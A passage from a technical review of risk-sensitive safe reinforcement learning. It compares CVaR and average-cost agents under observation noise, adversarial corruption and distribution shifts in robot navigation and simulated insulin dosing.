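where d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the combined radius of the robot and the obstacle, and m is the safety margin. A negative h means that the obstacle is inside the margin. To prevent this, the layer limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit gets stricter as h approaches zero. Because the obstacle may continue forwards or suddenly turn left or right, the layer applies the limit to the CVaR of its possible movements. CVaR here covers the next moment's movement, whereas in most of the earlier agents it covered the return of a whole episode.

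Wang and colleagues trained the robot with 20 moving obstacles of radius 0.4 metres. They then tested it with 30 obstacles, and separately with obstacles of radius 0.5 metres. They compared it with a conventional controller that applies CVaR at a fixed risk level, a plain reinforcement-learning agent, and the same plain agent with a safety layer added after training. Each figure comes from 500 episodes:

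| Controller | Collisions, training conditions | Collisions, 30 obstacles | Collisions, larger obstacles | Travel time, 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCVaR | 2.6% | 7.8% | 3.2% | 16.3 s |
| Plain agent with added safety layer | 35.0% | 51.8% | 41.8% | 6.3 s |
| Plain agent | 41.8% | 57.6% | 50.4% | 5.9 s |
| CVaR controller, fixed risk level | 45.4% | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 s |

DiffCVaR was far safer than the others in both tests, but it had been before the change too. With 30 obstacles, its collision rate tripled, though it rose by only 5 percentage points, compared with 14 to 17 for the others. Another CVaR controller, which adjusts its risk level by a hand-written rule, collided in 48.0% of runs in the training conditions, slightly more than with a fixed level. Adjusting the risk level therefore isn't enough by itself.

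It isn't clear whether DiffCVaR slowed down because of the larger crowd. Wang and colleagues report its travel time with 20 obstacles as 6.9 seconds in their main comparison but 14.4 seconds in a second experiment, for what appears to be the same system with identical success and collision rates. With 30 obstacles, the robot took either more than twice as long or about the same time, depending on which figure is right. The travel times also count only successful runs, so the other controllers' averages leave out the many runs that ended in a crash.

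The second experiment removed parts of the system, again with 20 obstacles. Without the safety layer, the robot collided in 19.6% of runs, less than half the plain agent's 41.8%. Adding the layer with a fixed margin and fixed risk levels reduced the collision rate to 14.4%. Letting the network adjust only the risk levels barely changed this (14.0%), while letting it adjust only the margin reduced the rate to 7.6%. Letting it adjust both reduced it to 2.6%. Adjusting the risk levels therefore helped mainly when the margin could also change. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment with 30 obstacles or with larger obstacles.

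The robot's total risk level also stayed the same. Wang and colleagues fixed it at 0.5, and the network divided this total among the three nearest obstacles, so more caution towards one meant less towards another. The simulator gave the safety layer the probabilities of the obstacles' possible movements. A real robot would have to predict these probabilities, and its predictions could become less accurate in an unfamiliar crowd.

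### Who chooses the risk level?

Users of a risk-conditioned agent can set its risk parameter α at test time, with lower values making it more cautious. Choi and colleagues trained theirs with a random α in each episode, then tested it in 50 new simulated environments from the same generator. With widely spaced distance sensors, it averaged 0.19 collisions per episode at α = 0.25 and 0.55 at α = 1. With a narrow field of view, it had the fewest collisions at α = 0.5, averaging 0.59, compared with 0.67 at α = 0.25 and 1.15 at α = 1. The difference between 0.59 and 0.67 could be chance, but α = 0.25 also earned about 10% less reward than α = 0.5, so the extra caution had no clear benefit.

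One level of caution may not suit even a single route. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) steered a simulated four-legged robot through an obstacle course while changing its risk setting. When risk-averse, the robot went down steep stairs safely every time but did not attempt to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step into an 85-centimetre pit. When risk-seeking, it usually got over the barrier, but it fell on most attempts at the stairs and often crashed in the pit. The operator had to know which obstacle was coming and decide whether crossing it was worth the risk of falling.

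That decision depends partly on what the user wants. Yoo, Park and Woo (2024), in *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, note that a self-driving delivery service may prioritize time, while one that transports young children may put safety first. Their agent accepts many risk measures besides CVaR, but the user still has to supply one.

An automatic rule can set α in place of the operator, for example by lowering it as obstacles get closer. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, object that such rules miss dangers the sensors don't detect, such as water currents, and that agents usually train with one α for a whole episode, so they get little practice at changing it mid-episode. At test time, their own agent considers many weightings of the return's quantiles instead of a single α, and picks the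 action with the best score under the least favourable weighting. They report fewer collisions and more successes in several simulated environments, but the method still relies on the quantiles learned in training.

Zeng and Dixit instead let the robot find the best risk level by trial and error. Their program tries the policies at α = 0.05 and 0.25 and the PPO policy for short periods. It then repeatedly chooses the policy with the highest score, which is the average return so far plus a bonus that is larger for policies it has tried less often. Within about two minutes, it settled on PPO on flat ground and α = 0.25 on the ramp. On the grass, it divided its choices almost evenly between those two and rejected α = 0.05, which had the highest success rate but earned slightly less reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their method doesn't favour safer policies with lower rewards.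 The robot also has to try the less suitable policies before rejecting them, and it may fall while doing so.

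## Do risk-averse agents stay safe when their observations are noisy or corrupted?

When the speed readings of Zeng and Dixit's simulated robot drifted, their most cautious policies earned nearly twice PPO's return. PPO earned the most reward when the real robot walked on ordinary flat ground, so the cautious policies probably weren't just better in general. Caution can therefore help with a faulty sensor. But the robot had trained with some sensor noise, and Zeng and Dixit measured return, not whether the robot stayed within a safety limit. The most detailed tests of safety limits under faulty observations used average-cost agents, which often broke their limits.

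The results depend heavily on the kind of error. Random noise changes each reading by chance, as a cheap sensor might. In worst-case corruption, an algorithm searches for the most damaging errors that change each reading by at most a set amount, ε. Worst-case errors do more harm because they all push the agent the same way, while random errors partly cancel out. Suppose an action depends equally on 48 readings, the number of lidar readings at level 1 of Goal. If random errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, worst-case errors move the action 12 times as far as random ones typically do.

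The timing of the errors also matters. An agent that trains with noisy readings can learn to allow for them, for instance by keeping further from hazards. If the noise appears only during testing, the agent has to rely on whatever caution it learned with clean readings.

### CPPO with noise only in the test

Ying and colleagues trained CPPO, their CVaR-constrained version of PPO, with clean observations and then added Gaussian noise to the observations during testing. Larger noise reduced returns more. CPPO did clearly better than the other algorithms in Swimmer and Hopper. In a second test, they used a simple form of worst-case corruption, shifting the observation one small step in the direction calculated to do the most harm. In that test, CPPO did better in HalfCheetah as well.

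CPPO already had its largest leads over PPO in these three tasks, so, as with the changes in mass, its higher returns under noise may simply reflect those leads. The paper plots the returns but gives no numbers for how much each agent's returns fell.

PG-CMDP (the older CVaR method) and VPG (which is risk-neutral) again lost little return because their returns were already low. The theoretical bound for observation shifts doesn't establish whether risk-averse agents stay safe either, since a CVaR constraint doesn't directly make a policy less sensitive to its input.

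### Distributional agents trained with noise

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, studied noise present throughout training. Their agents are distributional but not risk-averse, because they maximize average return.

Their explanation for why such agents might cope better concerns the critic's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In the simplest case, an ordinary critic multiplies the observation x by weights w to estimate the return, and its loss is the squared difference between this estimate and a target. The sensitivity of the loss to the observation is proportional to

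|target − w·x| × ‖w‖.

If noise moves the estimate far from the target, this sensitivity grows without limit.

C51, an early distributional algorithm, instead divides the possible returns into 51 ranges and estimates the probability of each. If pᵢ is the target probability for range i and fᵢ is the critic's estimate, the loss is −Σ pᵢ log fᵢ, and its gradient with respect to the observation is

Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ) wᵢ.

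Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so noise can't make this gradient arbitrarily large. Sun and colleagues prove that its size is at most kl, where k is the number of ranges and l is the largest allowed size of any wᵢ. This limit could be lowered to 2l, because the absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Even in C51, the gradient for the weights, which training adjusts, grows with the size of the observation. The contrast with an ordinary critic is also weaker when the noise is limited to ε, because the ordinary critic's error is then bounded. An ordinary critic could also get similar protection without learning a distribution, by using a loss that limits the influence of large errors.

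The experiments compared standard agents with distributional versions that used either C51 or quantile regression. The table gives the percentage of its noise-free return that each agent kept. The standard agent is deep Q-learning in CartPole and the Atari games Breakout and Qbert, and soft actor-critic in the two robot tasks. Noise sizes are standard deviations for random noise and ε for worst-case corruption.

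| Task | Noise | Standard | C51 | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Random, 0.05 | 44.2% | 67.0% | 54.5% |
| CartPole | Random, 0.1 | 28.6% | 47.3% | 43.4% |
| CartPole | Worst-case, 0.05 | 34.8% | 75.6% | 26.0% |
| CartPole | Worst-case, 0.1 | 18.6% | 70.6% | 24.8% |
| Breakout | Random, 0.01 | 59.1% | 146.5% | 81.1% |
| Breakout | Random, 0.05 | about 0% | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Breakout | Worst-case, 0.0005 | 29.8% | 61.0% | 107.1% |
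| Breakout | Worst-case, 0.001 | about 0% | 6.3% | 132.6% |
| Qbert | Random, 0.05 | 10.8% | – | 34.5% |
| Ant | Worst-case, 0.02 | about 0% | 74.0% | – |
| Ant | Worst-case, 0.1 | about 0% | 20.5% | – |
| Humanoid standing up | Worst-case, 0.03 | 92.1% | 91.8% | – |
| Humanoid standing up | Worst-case, 0.1 | 81.7% | 87.1% | – |

The distributional agents kept more of their return in most of these tests. The percentages are a fair comparison in CartPole and Breakout, where all three agents had similar returns without noise. The CartPole results are reliable because they come from 200 training runs per agent. The Atari results come from only three runs each, so the figures above 100% could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that a little noise may have helped the agents explore.

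The distributional agents' gradients were smaller in the two robot tasks, as the theory predicts. However, the proof covers only C51 and doesn't explain why the quantile agent did much better than C51 under worst-case corruption in Breakout but much worse in CartPole.

If a distributional critic makes training more stable under noise, a risk-averse distributional agent may beat a standard agent without its caution contributing anything.

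### Safety limits under corrupted observations

None of these experiments measured cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured it in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, using PPO-Lagrangian, an average-cost agent, with three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") and two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast but incurs a cost if it breaks a speed limit or crosses a boundary. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside a safe zone but incurs a cost if it leaves the zone.

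The agents trained with clean observations and a cost limit of 5 per episode. Liu and colleagues then tested five training runs per task, for 50 episodes each, with ε = 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. One form of worst-case corruption tries to maximise the agent's cost. At each step, it makes up to 200 small adjustments to the observation, looking for one that leads the agent to choose the action with the highest predicted cost in its true situation. Another form does the same for reward. The average costs were:

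| Task | Clean | Random noise | Cost-maximising | Reward-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

All six agents stayed within the limit with clean observations. Random noise pushed four of them over it, and both kinds of worst-case corruption pushed all six far over. In Car-Run, cost-maximising corruption also raised the reward from 561 to 625. Each Car-Run episode has 200 steps, so the car was probably speeding almost the whole time.

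Corrupting observations to maximise the agent's reward caused even more cost in three of the tasks, because an agent already earning the most reward its cost limit allows can earn more only by exceeding that limit. Someone who monitored only the reward might think the agent had improved.

Cost-maximising corruption should in theory cause at least as much cost as any other corruption of the same size. But the method relies on a learned estimate of future cost, and its search can miss the most harmful observation, so the true worst case may be worse than any figure in the table.

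Corruption that reduces reward doesn't necessarily make an agent less safe. When Liu and colleagues corrupted an agent's observations in Car-Run to minimise reward, the reward fell to 497 and the safety cost to zero, presumably because a slower car is less likely to break the speed limit. So keeping a high return under corruption wouldn't show that CPPO could stay within a safety limit.

Total cost can also understate the damage corruption does. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) notes that corruption that ends an episode early can do more damage yet lower the total cost, because the agent has fewer steps in which to incur cost. This may have happened in Drone-Circle, where cost-maximising corruption cut the reward from 707 to 153 but produced the lowest cost of the six tasks.

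Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in three other average-cost algorithms. In Car-Run, all three had an average cost below 1 with clean observations. Under cost-maximising corruption, the cost rose to 23 for CVPO, 27 for FOCOPS and between 42 and 168 for SAC-Lagrangian, depending on how strongly its training encouraged random actions.

### Why agents with a cost limit are fragile

Liu and colleagues prove that if breaking an average-cost limit would bring more reward, the best policy within the limit has an average cost exactly equal to it. Suppose the limit is 5, a careful policy has an average cost of 2 and earns 500, and a reckless one has an average cost of 182 and earns 620. An agent that is reckless in one episode out of 60 and careful in the rest has an average cost of exactly 5 and earns 502, so the careful policy isn't the best one allowed. The same argument applies to any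 policy whose average cost is below the limit. Any extra cost would therefore put the best policy over the limit.

But this can't fully explain the results, because four of the six trained agents had costs of 1.3 or less, well below the cost limit of 5. A more likely explanation for Car-Run is that the car drove just under the speed limit. The cost is 0 just below that speed and 1 per step just above it, so an agent with almost no cost can still have very little room for error.

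A policy that reacts less sharply to its observations should be harder to mislead. Liu and colleagues prove that a single false observation can raise the expected discounted cost by at most

2LεC × (p + γ/(1 − γ)),

where L measures how sharply the policy reacts, C is the largest cost in one step and p is the highest probability that any action leads straight to an unsafe state. They interpret p as a reason to keep a safe distance from danger. At their γ of 0.995, however, γ/(1 − γ) is 199, so reducing p from 1 to 0 lowers the bound by only 0.5%. The bound gives a much stronger reason to make the policy less sensitive.

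Reducing sensitivity didn't reliably work in the experiments, though. One method trained the agent to act similarly on true and corrupted observations. When the corruption was chosen to maximise cost, this training reduced the cost from 184 to 14 in Car-Run but raised it from 39 to 126 in Car-Circle.

### Training with corrupted observations

Training with random noise reduced the cost under random noise in all six tasks, for example from 16.7 to 1.0 in Car-Run, and only Drone-Circle remained over the limit. In Car-Run, the cost under cost-maximising corruption stayed at 184. In Drone-Run, the training reduced the cost under that corruption from 79 to almost zero, but reward-maximising corruption still produced a cost of 33.

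Liu and colleagues got better results from adversarial training, in which the agent trains on worst-case corruption that gradually increases in size. These are the results for agents trained with the cost-maximising kind:

| Task | Reward lost with clean observations | Cost, cost-maximising | Cost, reward-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 24% | 3.0 | 13.5 |
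| Ant-Run | 12% | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 40% | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 56% | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 35% | 1.9 | 9.0 |

Every agent stayed within the limit of 5 under the corruption it had trained with. Under reward-maximising corruption, which none of them had trained with, five of the six exceeded the limit, although by much less than the original agents. What they learned therefore carried over only partly.

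Agents trained with reward-maximising corruption generalised better, exceeding the limit in only two tasks under cost-maximising corruption, with costs of 6.8 and 5.7. All these tests used the same ε as in training, so they don't show what would happen with larger errors.

In Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues also trained two average-cost agents, PCRPO and CRPO, on the Walker2d robot with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.3) in their observations. Both agents earned less reward than without noise. As in the tests with noisy actions, the agents were trained with the noise, so this wasn't a zero-shot test. In another experiment, a large language model chose the errors in the observations of PPO, a risk-neutral agent, on the Ant robot. These errors reduced PPO's performance more than random errors from the same range, and more frequent attacks reduced it further.

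Real sensor faults often last for many steps, so their errors are correlated over time. *TCRL* (2026) trains agents that have a cost limit against such corruption. It estimates the worst-case cost directly, without building an attacker, which could avoid some of the computation that adversarial training requires.

### Would a limit on the worst episodes leave more room for error?

A limit on tail cost should leave a wider safety margin than a limit on average cost if the agent's behaviour varied during training. Suppose a car's speed varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.02 around its target, and an episode has a cost of 200 if the car exceeds the speed limit and 0 otherwise. Limiting the average cost to 5 allows speeding in 2.5% of episodes, so the car can aim for a speed 0.039 below the speed limit. If the limit of 5 applies instead to the average cost of the worst 10%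 of episodes, the car can speed in only 0.25% of all episodes and has to aim for 0.056 below the speed limit.

When a faulty sensor makes the car drive 0.05 faster than intended, the average-cost agent speeds in about 71% of episodes, with an average cost of 141. The agent with the tail limit speeds in 38%, with an average cost of 76. It is safer, but it still exceeds its limit by a wide margin.

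If the speed never varied in training, both agents could drive just below the speed limit without penalty, and the same fault would make both exceed it in every episode. This simplified example is not experimental evidence, but it suggests that a tail limit protects against sensor errors only to the extent that training included similar variation.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) addresses this situation more directly by training a robot with a limit on the CVaR of its cost and then letting it act on observations with errors of up to ε. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also seeks guarantees, in this case minimum performance levels for risk-sensitive agents under worst-case corruption.

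The navigation robot is also protected because it starts to incur a cost before it is close enough to an obstacle to count as a collision. If the cost starts at 30 centimetres and a collision is counted at 10, a robot trying to avoid all cost can misjudge its distance by almost 20 centimetres without a collision. An average-cost agent would get the same protection, so a low collision rate alone wouldn't show that the CVaR limit had helped.

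## Do safety limits met in training hold in new layouts and changed conditions?

Agents trained to limit average cost exceeded their limits when their observations were wrong. They might also exceed them when the sensors work but the hazards have moved or the robot responds differently. A limit on tail cost should leave a larger margin for such changes, but there is little direct evidence either way. The main Safety Gym results for tail-sensitive agents come from their training conditions, and three zero-shot tests of safety limits from 2025 and 2026 included no CVaR agent.

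### Tail-sensitive agents in Safety Gym

With a quantile critic, Yang and colleagues' worst-case soft actor-critic was safer but earned less reward when its limit applied to the worst half of episodes instead of the average. Caution doesn't always reduce reward, however. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, trained agents that pay more attention to bad episodes without discarding the good ones. Their algorithm ranks each batch of 30 episodes from worst to best and weights an episode at rank p (from 0 to 1) by the slope of

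w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At η = 0, every episode counts equally. At η = 0.5, an episode at the 5th percentile counts about twice as much as in ordinary training, and one at the 95th percentile about 0.4 times as much. This makes the agent risk-averse, though it doesn't use CVaR.

The team tested the Point and Car robots in Goal, Button and Push at level 2, with five training runs for each task. In the first experiment, every unsafe event reduced the reward by a fixed amount. The agents at η = 0.5 had a higher total reward and a lower cost than PPO and TRPO in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, the team had to reduce η to 0.25 to get the same result.

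The second experiment added a limit on average cost, set at half the cost of an agent that ignores safety. Markowitz and colleagues compared their agent with three average-cost agents: FOCOPS and two versions of reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO). Their agent earned the most reward in all six tasks, at about the same cost as the others.

Better exploration may explain part of this advantage. Agents normally act less randomly as they learn, and the extra weight on bad episodes slowed this decline. Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because FOCOPS acted even more randomly and earned less reward. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that their agent also kept working on whatever it was doing worst. The limit still applied to average cost, so equal costs don't show that the agent's worst episodes were safer.

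*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied penalties that are rare even inside a hazard. In its Safety Gym tasks, each step in a hazard had a 5% or 3% chance of a penalty. At 5%, a robot that spends ten steps in a hazard has about a 60% chance of avoiding a penalty, so an agent can easily learn to treat a shortcut through the hazard as safe.

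Their agent, EVAC, is a distributional agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05. Its critic learns most of the return distribution in the usual way but fits a curve to the worst 4%. The curve, a generalised Pareto distribution, gives the probability that a loss exceeds the threshold by no more than x:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the probability of very large losses falls. Estimating two numbers takes less data than estimating every extreme quantile separately, and the curve can extend beyond the largest loss in the data. But EVAC fits the curve to its critic's estimates, so a danger that never affected those estimates won't affect the curve.

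In the first task, one large hazard lay on the direct route to the goal. In the second, there were several smaller hazards near the goal. The failure rate is the percentage of steps spent in a hazard:

| Agent | Failure rate, one large hazard | Reward | Failure rate, several small hazards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC with DDPG | 18.3% | 4.20 | 20.2% | 5.22 |
| RAAC with TD3 | 12.1% | 5.55 | 22.3% | 4.87 |
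| Distributional soft actor-critic | 10.9% | 5.21 | 12.9% | 5.51 |
| EVAC | 0.0% | 5.71 | 2.6% | 5.61 |

EVAC avoided the large hazard completely, but its episodes took 254 steps, compared with 198 to 220 for the other agents. The table shows that similarly risk-averse agents can differ greatly in safety because one estimates the tail better. Somavaji NS and colleagues compared EVAC only with other risk-averse agents, so we can't tell from the table how an average-cost agent would have done.

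None of these results involves a shift, since even randomised test layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts. An agent that meets its safety limit in these tests may still exceed it if the rooms become more crowded or the robot becomes harder to steer.

### New physics and extra hazards

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* tests both changes with the Point and Car robots in the Goal, Button, Push and Circle tasks. In one version of the experiment, the agents trained with physical parameters between 0.25 and 1.75 times their usual values, then were tested at 0.1 to 0.25 or 1.75 to 2.5 times those values. Each method had three training runs, and each trained policy played 100 test episodes.

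The test also adds two hazards to Goal, Button and Push. Only the fourth task, Circle, keeps its original layout and so tests changed physics alone.

The paper's own method has two parts. During training, an extra term in the objective discourages actions with high expected future cost. During the test, a shield checks the agent's actions before the robot carries them out:

1. The shield predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum of several learned functions. It keeps adjusting the weights to fit the robot's recent movements, so the predictions adapt to the new physics.
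2. It compares earlier predictions with what actually happened and finds an error Γ that should be exceeded only 2% of the time.
3. It samples several actions from the policy and accepts those predicted to leave the robot more than d + 2Γ from every obstacle, where d is the required distance. The margin is 2Γ because the robot's predicted position and the obstacle's could both be wrong.
4. It chooses at random among the safest accepted actions. If it accepts none, it picks the sampled action with the best predicted safety.

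The paper proves that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the 2% error rate and ε is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. If no action passes on 10% of steps, the bound is 11.8%, or a cost of 118 in a 1,000-step episode. The guarantee is weakest in crowded rooms and when the physics are hard to predict, because a larger Γ rules out more actions. The shield also needs the first 100 steps of each episode to collect data for its error estimate.

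The average-cost agents handled the shift poorly. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian earned high returns but often incurred costs, while constrained policy optimisation (CPO) kept costs low but earned little reward. A fourth method, the unrolling safety layer, which corrects unsafe actions as the agent runs, had inconsistent results, particularly with the Point robot. The combined method generally achieved high returns and low costs, even though it had to infer the physics while the other agents received the true parameters as input. None of these agents used CVaR.

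The paper shows the costs after the shift only in a scatter plot, but it gives numbers for two average-cost agents with and without its method, here with ten sampled actions per step. A cost rate of 2.5% equals the usual limit of 25 per episode.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | With both parts | RCPO | With both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 3.35% | 2.86% | 2.50% | 2.29% |
| Point Button | 2.94% | 2.87% | 1.69% | 1.98% |
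| Point Push | 1.15% | 0.92% | 0.63% | 0.65% |
| Point Circle | 13.38% | 2.42% | 2.47% | 2.16% |
| Car Goal | 3.36% | 3.79% | 2.23% | 1.84% |
| Car Button | 3.58% | 3.35% | 1.89% | 1.92% |
| Car Push | 1.14% | 1.12% | 0.60% | 0.86% |
| Car Circle | 2.57% | 1.01% | 1.58% | 1.44% |

The PPO-Lagrangian figures come from the end of training, and the RCPO figures aren't labeled as results from the shifted test. The method clearly helped PPO-Lagrangian in Circle, but most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. With RCPO, it reduced the cost in only four of the eight tasks. Even if it helps after a shift, the method doesn't make every agent safer under the training conditions.

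The same paper tests its method on HalfCheetah, with a speed limit and no obstacles. In training, fourteen properties of the robot, including the lengths of its body parts and the strength of its motors, varied between 0.7 and 1.3 times their usual values. In the test, they were between 0.4 and 0.7 or between 1.3 and 1.6 times those values. The method again achieved a better balance of reward and cost than RCPO, although RCPO was given the true values of these properties.

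### Patients who weren't in the training data

The clearest figures comparing safety in training and testing come from simulated diabetes care. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight algorithms that recommend insulin doses and meals. All eight were average-cost agents, so the results don't show how a CVaR agent would perform.

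Each policy trained on a single simulated patient from one age group and with one type of diabetes, then treated nine other patients without further training. This was a dynamics shift because the patients differed in ways the agent couldn't observe, such as how strongly they responded to insulin and how quickly they absorbed it.

Kwon and colleagues measured the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also used a risk index, which is the average of

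10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²,

where G is the glucose level. The index is close to zero at 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either end of the target range. It rises faster below the range than above it, so a reading of 40 scores about 36 and a reading of 210 about 14.

The table shows the time in range for each algorithm, along with the change on unseen patients after the team added a shield:

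| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
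| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

On the training patient, every algorithm except PCPO met both of the team's safety targets: more than 80% of the time in range and a risk index below 5. The other seven all missed both targets on unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, which added an average of about two and a half hours outside the range each day. Their risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6.

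The test was deliberately hard, which partly explains the size of this gap. Training on one patient doesn't reward an agent for learning to treat others, and training on several might have narrowed the gap. The evaluation episodes also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training. If the training patient's scores come from one-day episodes, the extra length could account for some of the drop. The targets are also clinical measures rather than the cost the agents learned to limit, although Kwon and colleagues found that the two were correlated.

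Their shield uses a model that predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours. The model combines several possible glucose curves and fits their weights to the patient's recent history. The shield makes an action less likely if the model predicts glucose will fall below 80 mg/dL or rise too high. The lower threshold is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70 to allow for prediction errors.

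Below 60 mg/dL, a separate emergency rule has the shield block insulin and recommend carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield leaves the decision to the original policy, because small prediction errors in this range had led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

The paper's abstract reports that the shield increased time in range by 13% to 14% for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but these gains apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. Across the three conditions, the gains average about 8 points for CPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. The average over all algorithms and conditions is 5.6 points. For patients without a pump, the shield increased time in range but also made glucose levels more variable with three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian.

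An extra layer of caution does not always improve safety. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low. It then recommended food, and glucose rose again.

### Hazards moved from the centre to the edge

An agent might cope better with a shift if it could learn from its first mistakes. In-context reinforcement learning tries to allow this without changing the agent's weights. The policy receives a record of its earlier episodes in the new environment and can use it to adjust its behaviour.

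*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a safety limit to this approach. Its algorithm, SCARED, trains the agent for several episodes in each of many environments. The agent's input includes a randomly chosen cost budget, and the algorithm subtracts each new cost from it during the episode. A standard PPO-Lagrangian agent doesn't receive its remaining budget as input.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tests SCARED in three navigation tasks where the goals and obstacles tend to be near the centre in training and near the edge in the test. The robot has no lidar in these tasks, so it can't see the goals or obstacles and has to work out where they are from the rewards and costs it has received.

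The researchers also added a shield to SCARED. Several critics estimate the future cost of each action, and the shield uses the highest estimate. If that estimate exceeds the remaining budget by an amount x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x). An action estimated to exceed the budget by 1 keeps 37% of its weight, and one estimated to exceed it by 5 keeps less than 1%. Using the highest estimate makes the shield more cautious, but neither agent optimised CVaR, and the limit applied to average cost.

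The table compares the shielded agent with SCARED alone, with results averaged over a range of budgets. In the last two tasks, the agent had to run at new target speeds from the same range as in training, so those tasks did not involve a shift.

| Task | What was new in the test | Change in return | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room (grid world) | Goals and obstacles near the edge | +54% | −44% |
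| Point navigation | Goals and obstacles near the edge | +36% | −2% |
| Car navigation | Goals and obstacles near the edge | +10% | −1% |
| Ant running | Speeds from the training range | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah running | Speeds from the training range | −39% | −81% |

With the Point and Car robots, the shield increased the return but hardly changed the cost. Kwon and colleagues report cost reductions of 25% for Point and 20% for Car, but these figures exclude the earliest episodes, when the shielded agent incurred more cost than SCARED. Those episodes could matter most for a real robot, which would learn where the hazards are by running into them.

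SCARED did fairly well after the hazards moved. Its average cost was 1.66 in the dark room, with budgets from 1 to 15, and 4.0 from the third episode onwards in Point navigation, with budgets from 10 to 50. So a change of layout doesn't always push an average-cost agent over its limit, at least if the agent trained in many environments and can keep track of its costs. But these results compare two agents after the same change, so they don't show how much the new layout increased either agent's cost.

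### Why a limit fails under new conditions

A cost limit normally affects the agent only during training. In PPO-Lagrangian, for example, the penalty weight on cost, λ, has no effect after training ends. If costs double in a new environment, the policy doesn't adjust, because it usually doesn't observe its own cost.

Costs often have little room to rise. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the agent with a quantile critic and an average limit had a cost of 23.41, so a 7% increase would take it past 25. With the tail limit, the average cost was 20.80, and it would have to rise by about 20% to pass 25. Level 2 of Goal has about 41% more costly objects per unit of area than level 1. If costs rose by the same proportion, they would reach about 33 with the average limit and 29 with the tail limit. Real costs may not rise in proportion, but the example shows that a tail limit can give some protection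 without giving enough.

An action that was safe in training may also be dangerous in a situation that looks identical but differs in a way the agent can't observe. Suppose a unit of insulin lowers one patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL and another's by 60. If both have a reading of 200, three units would bring the first patient down to a healthy 110 and the second to a life-threatening 20. An agent that trained only on the first patient would have no reason to expect this. Training on its worst episodes wouldn't help, because they would all come from the first patient.

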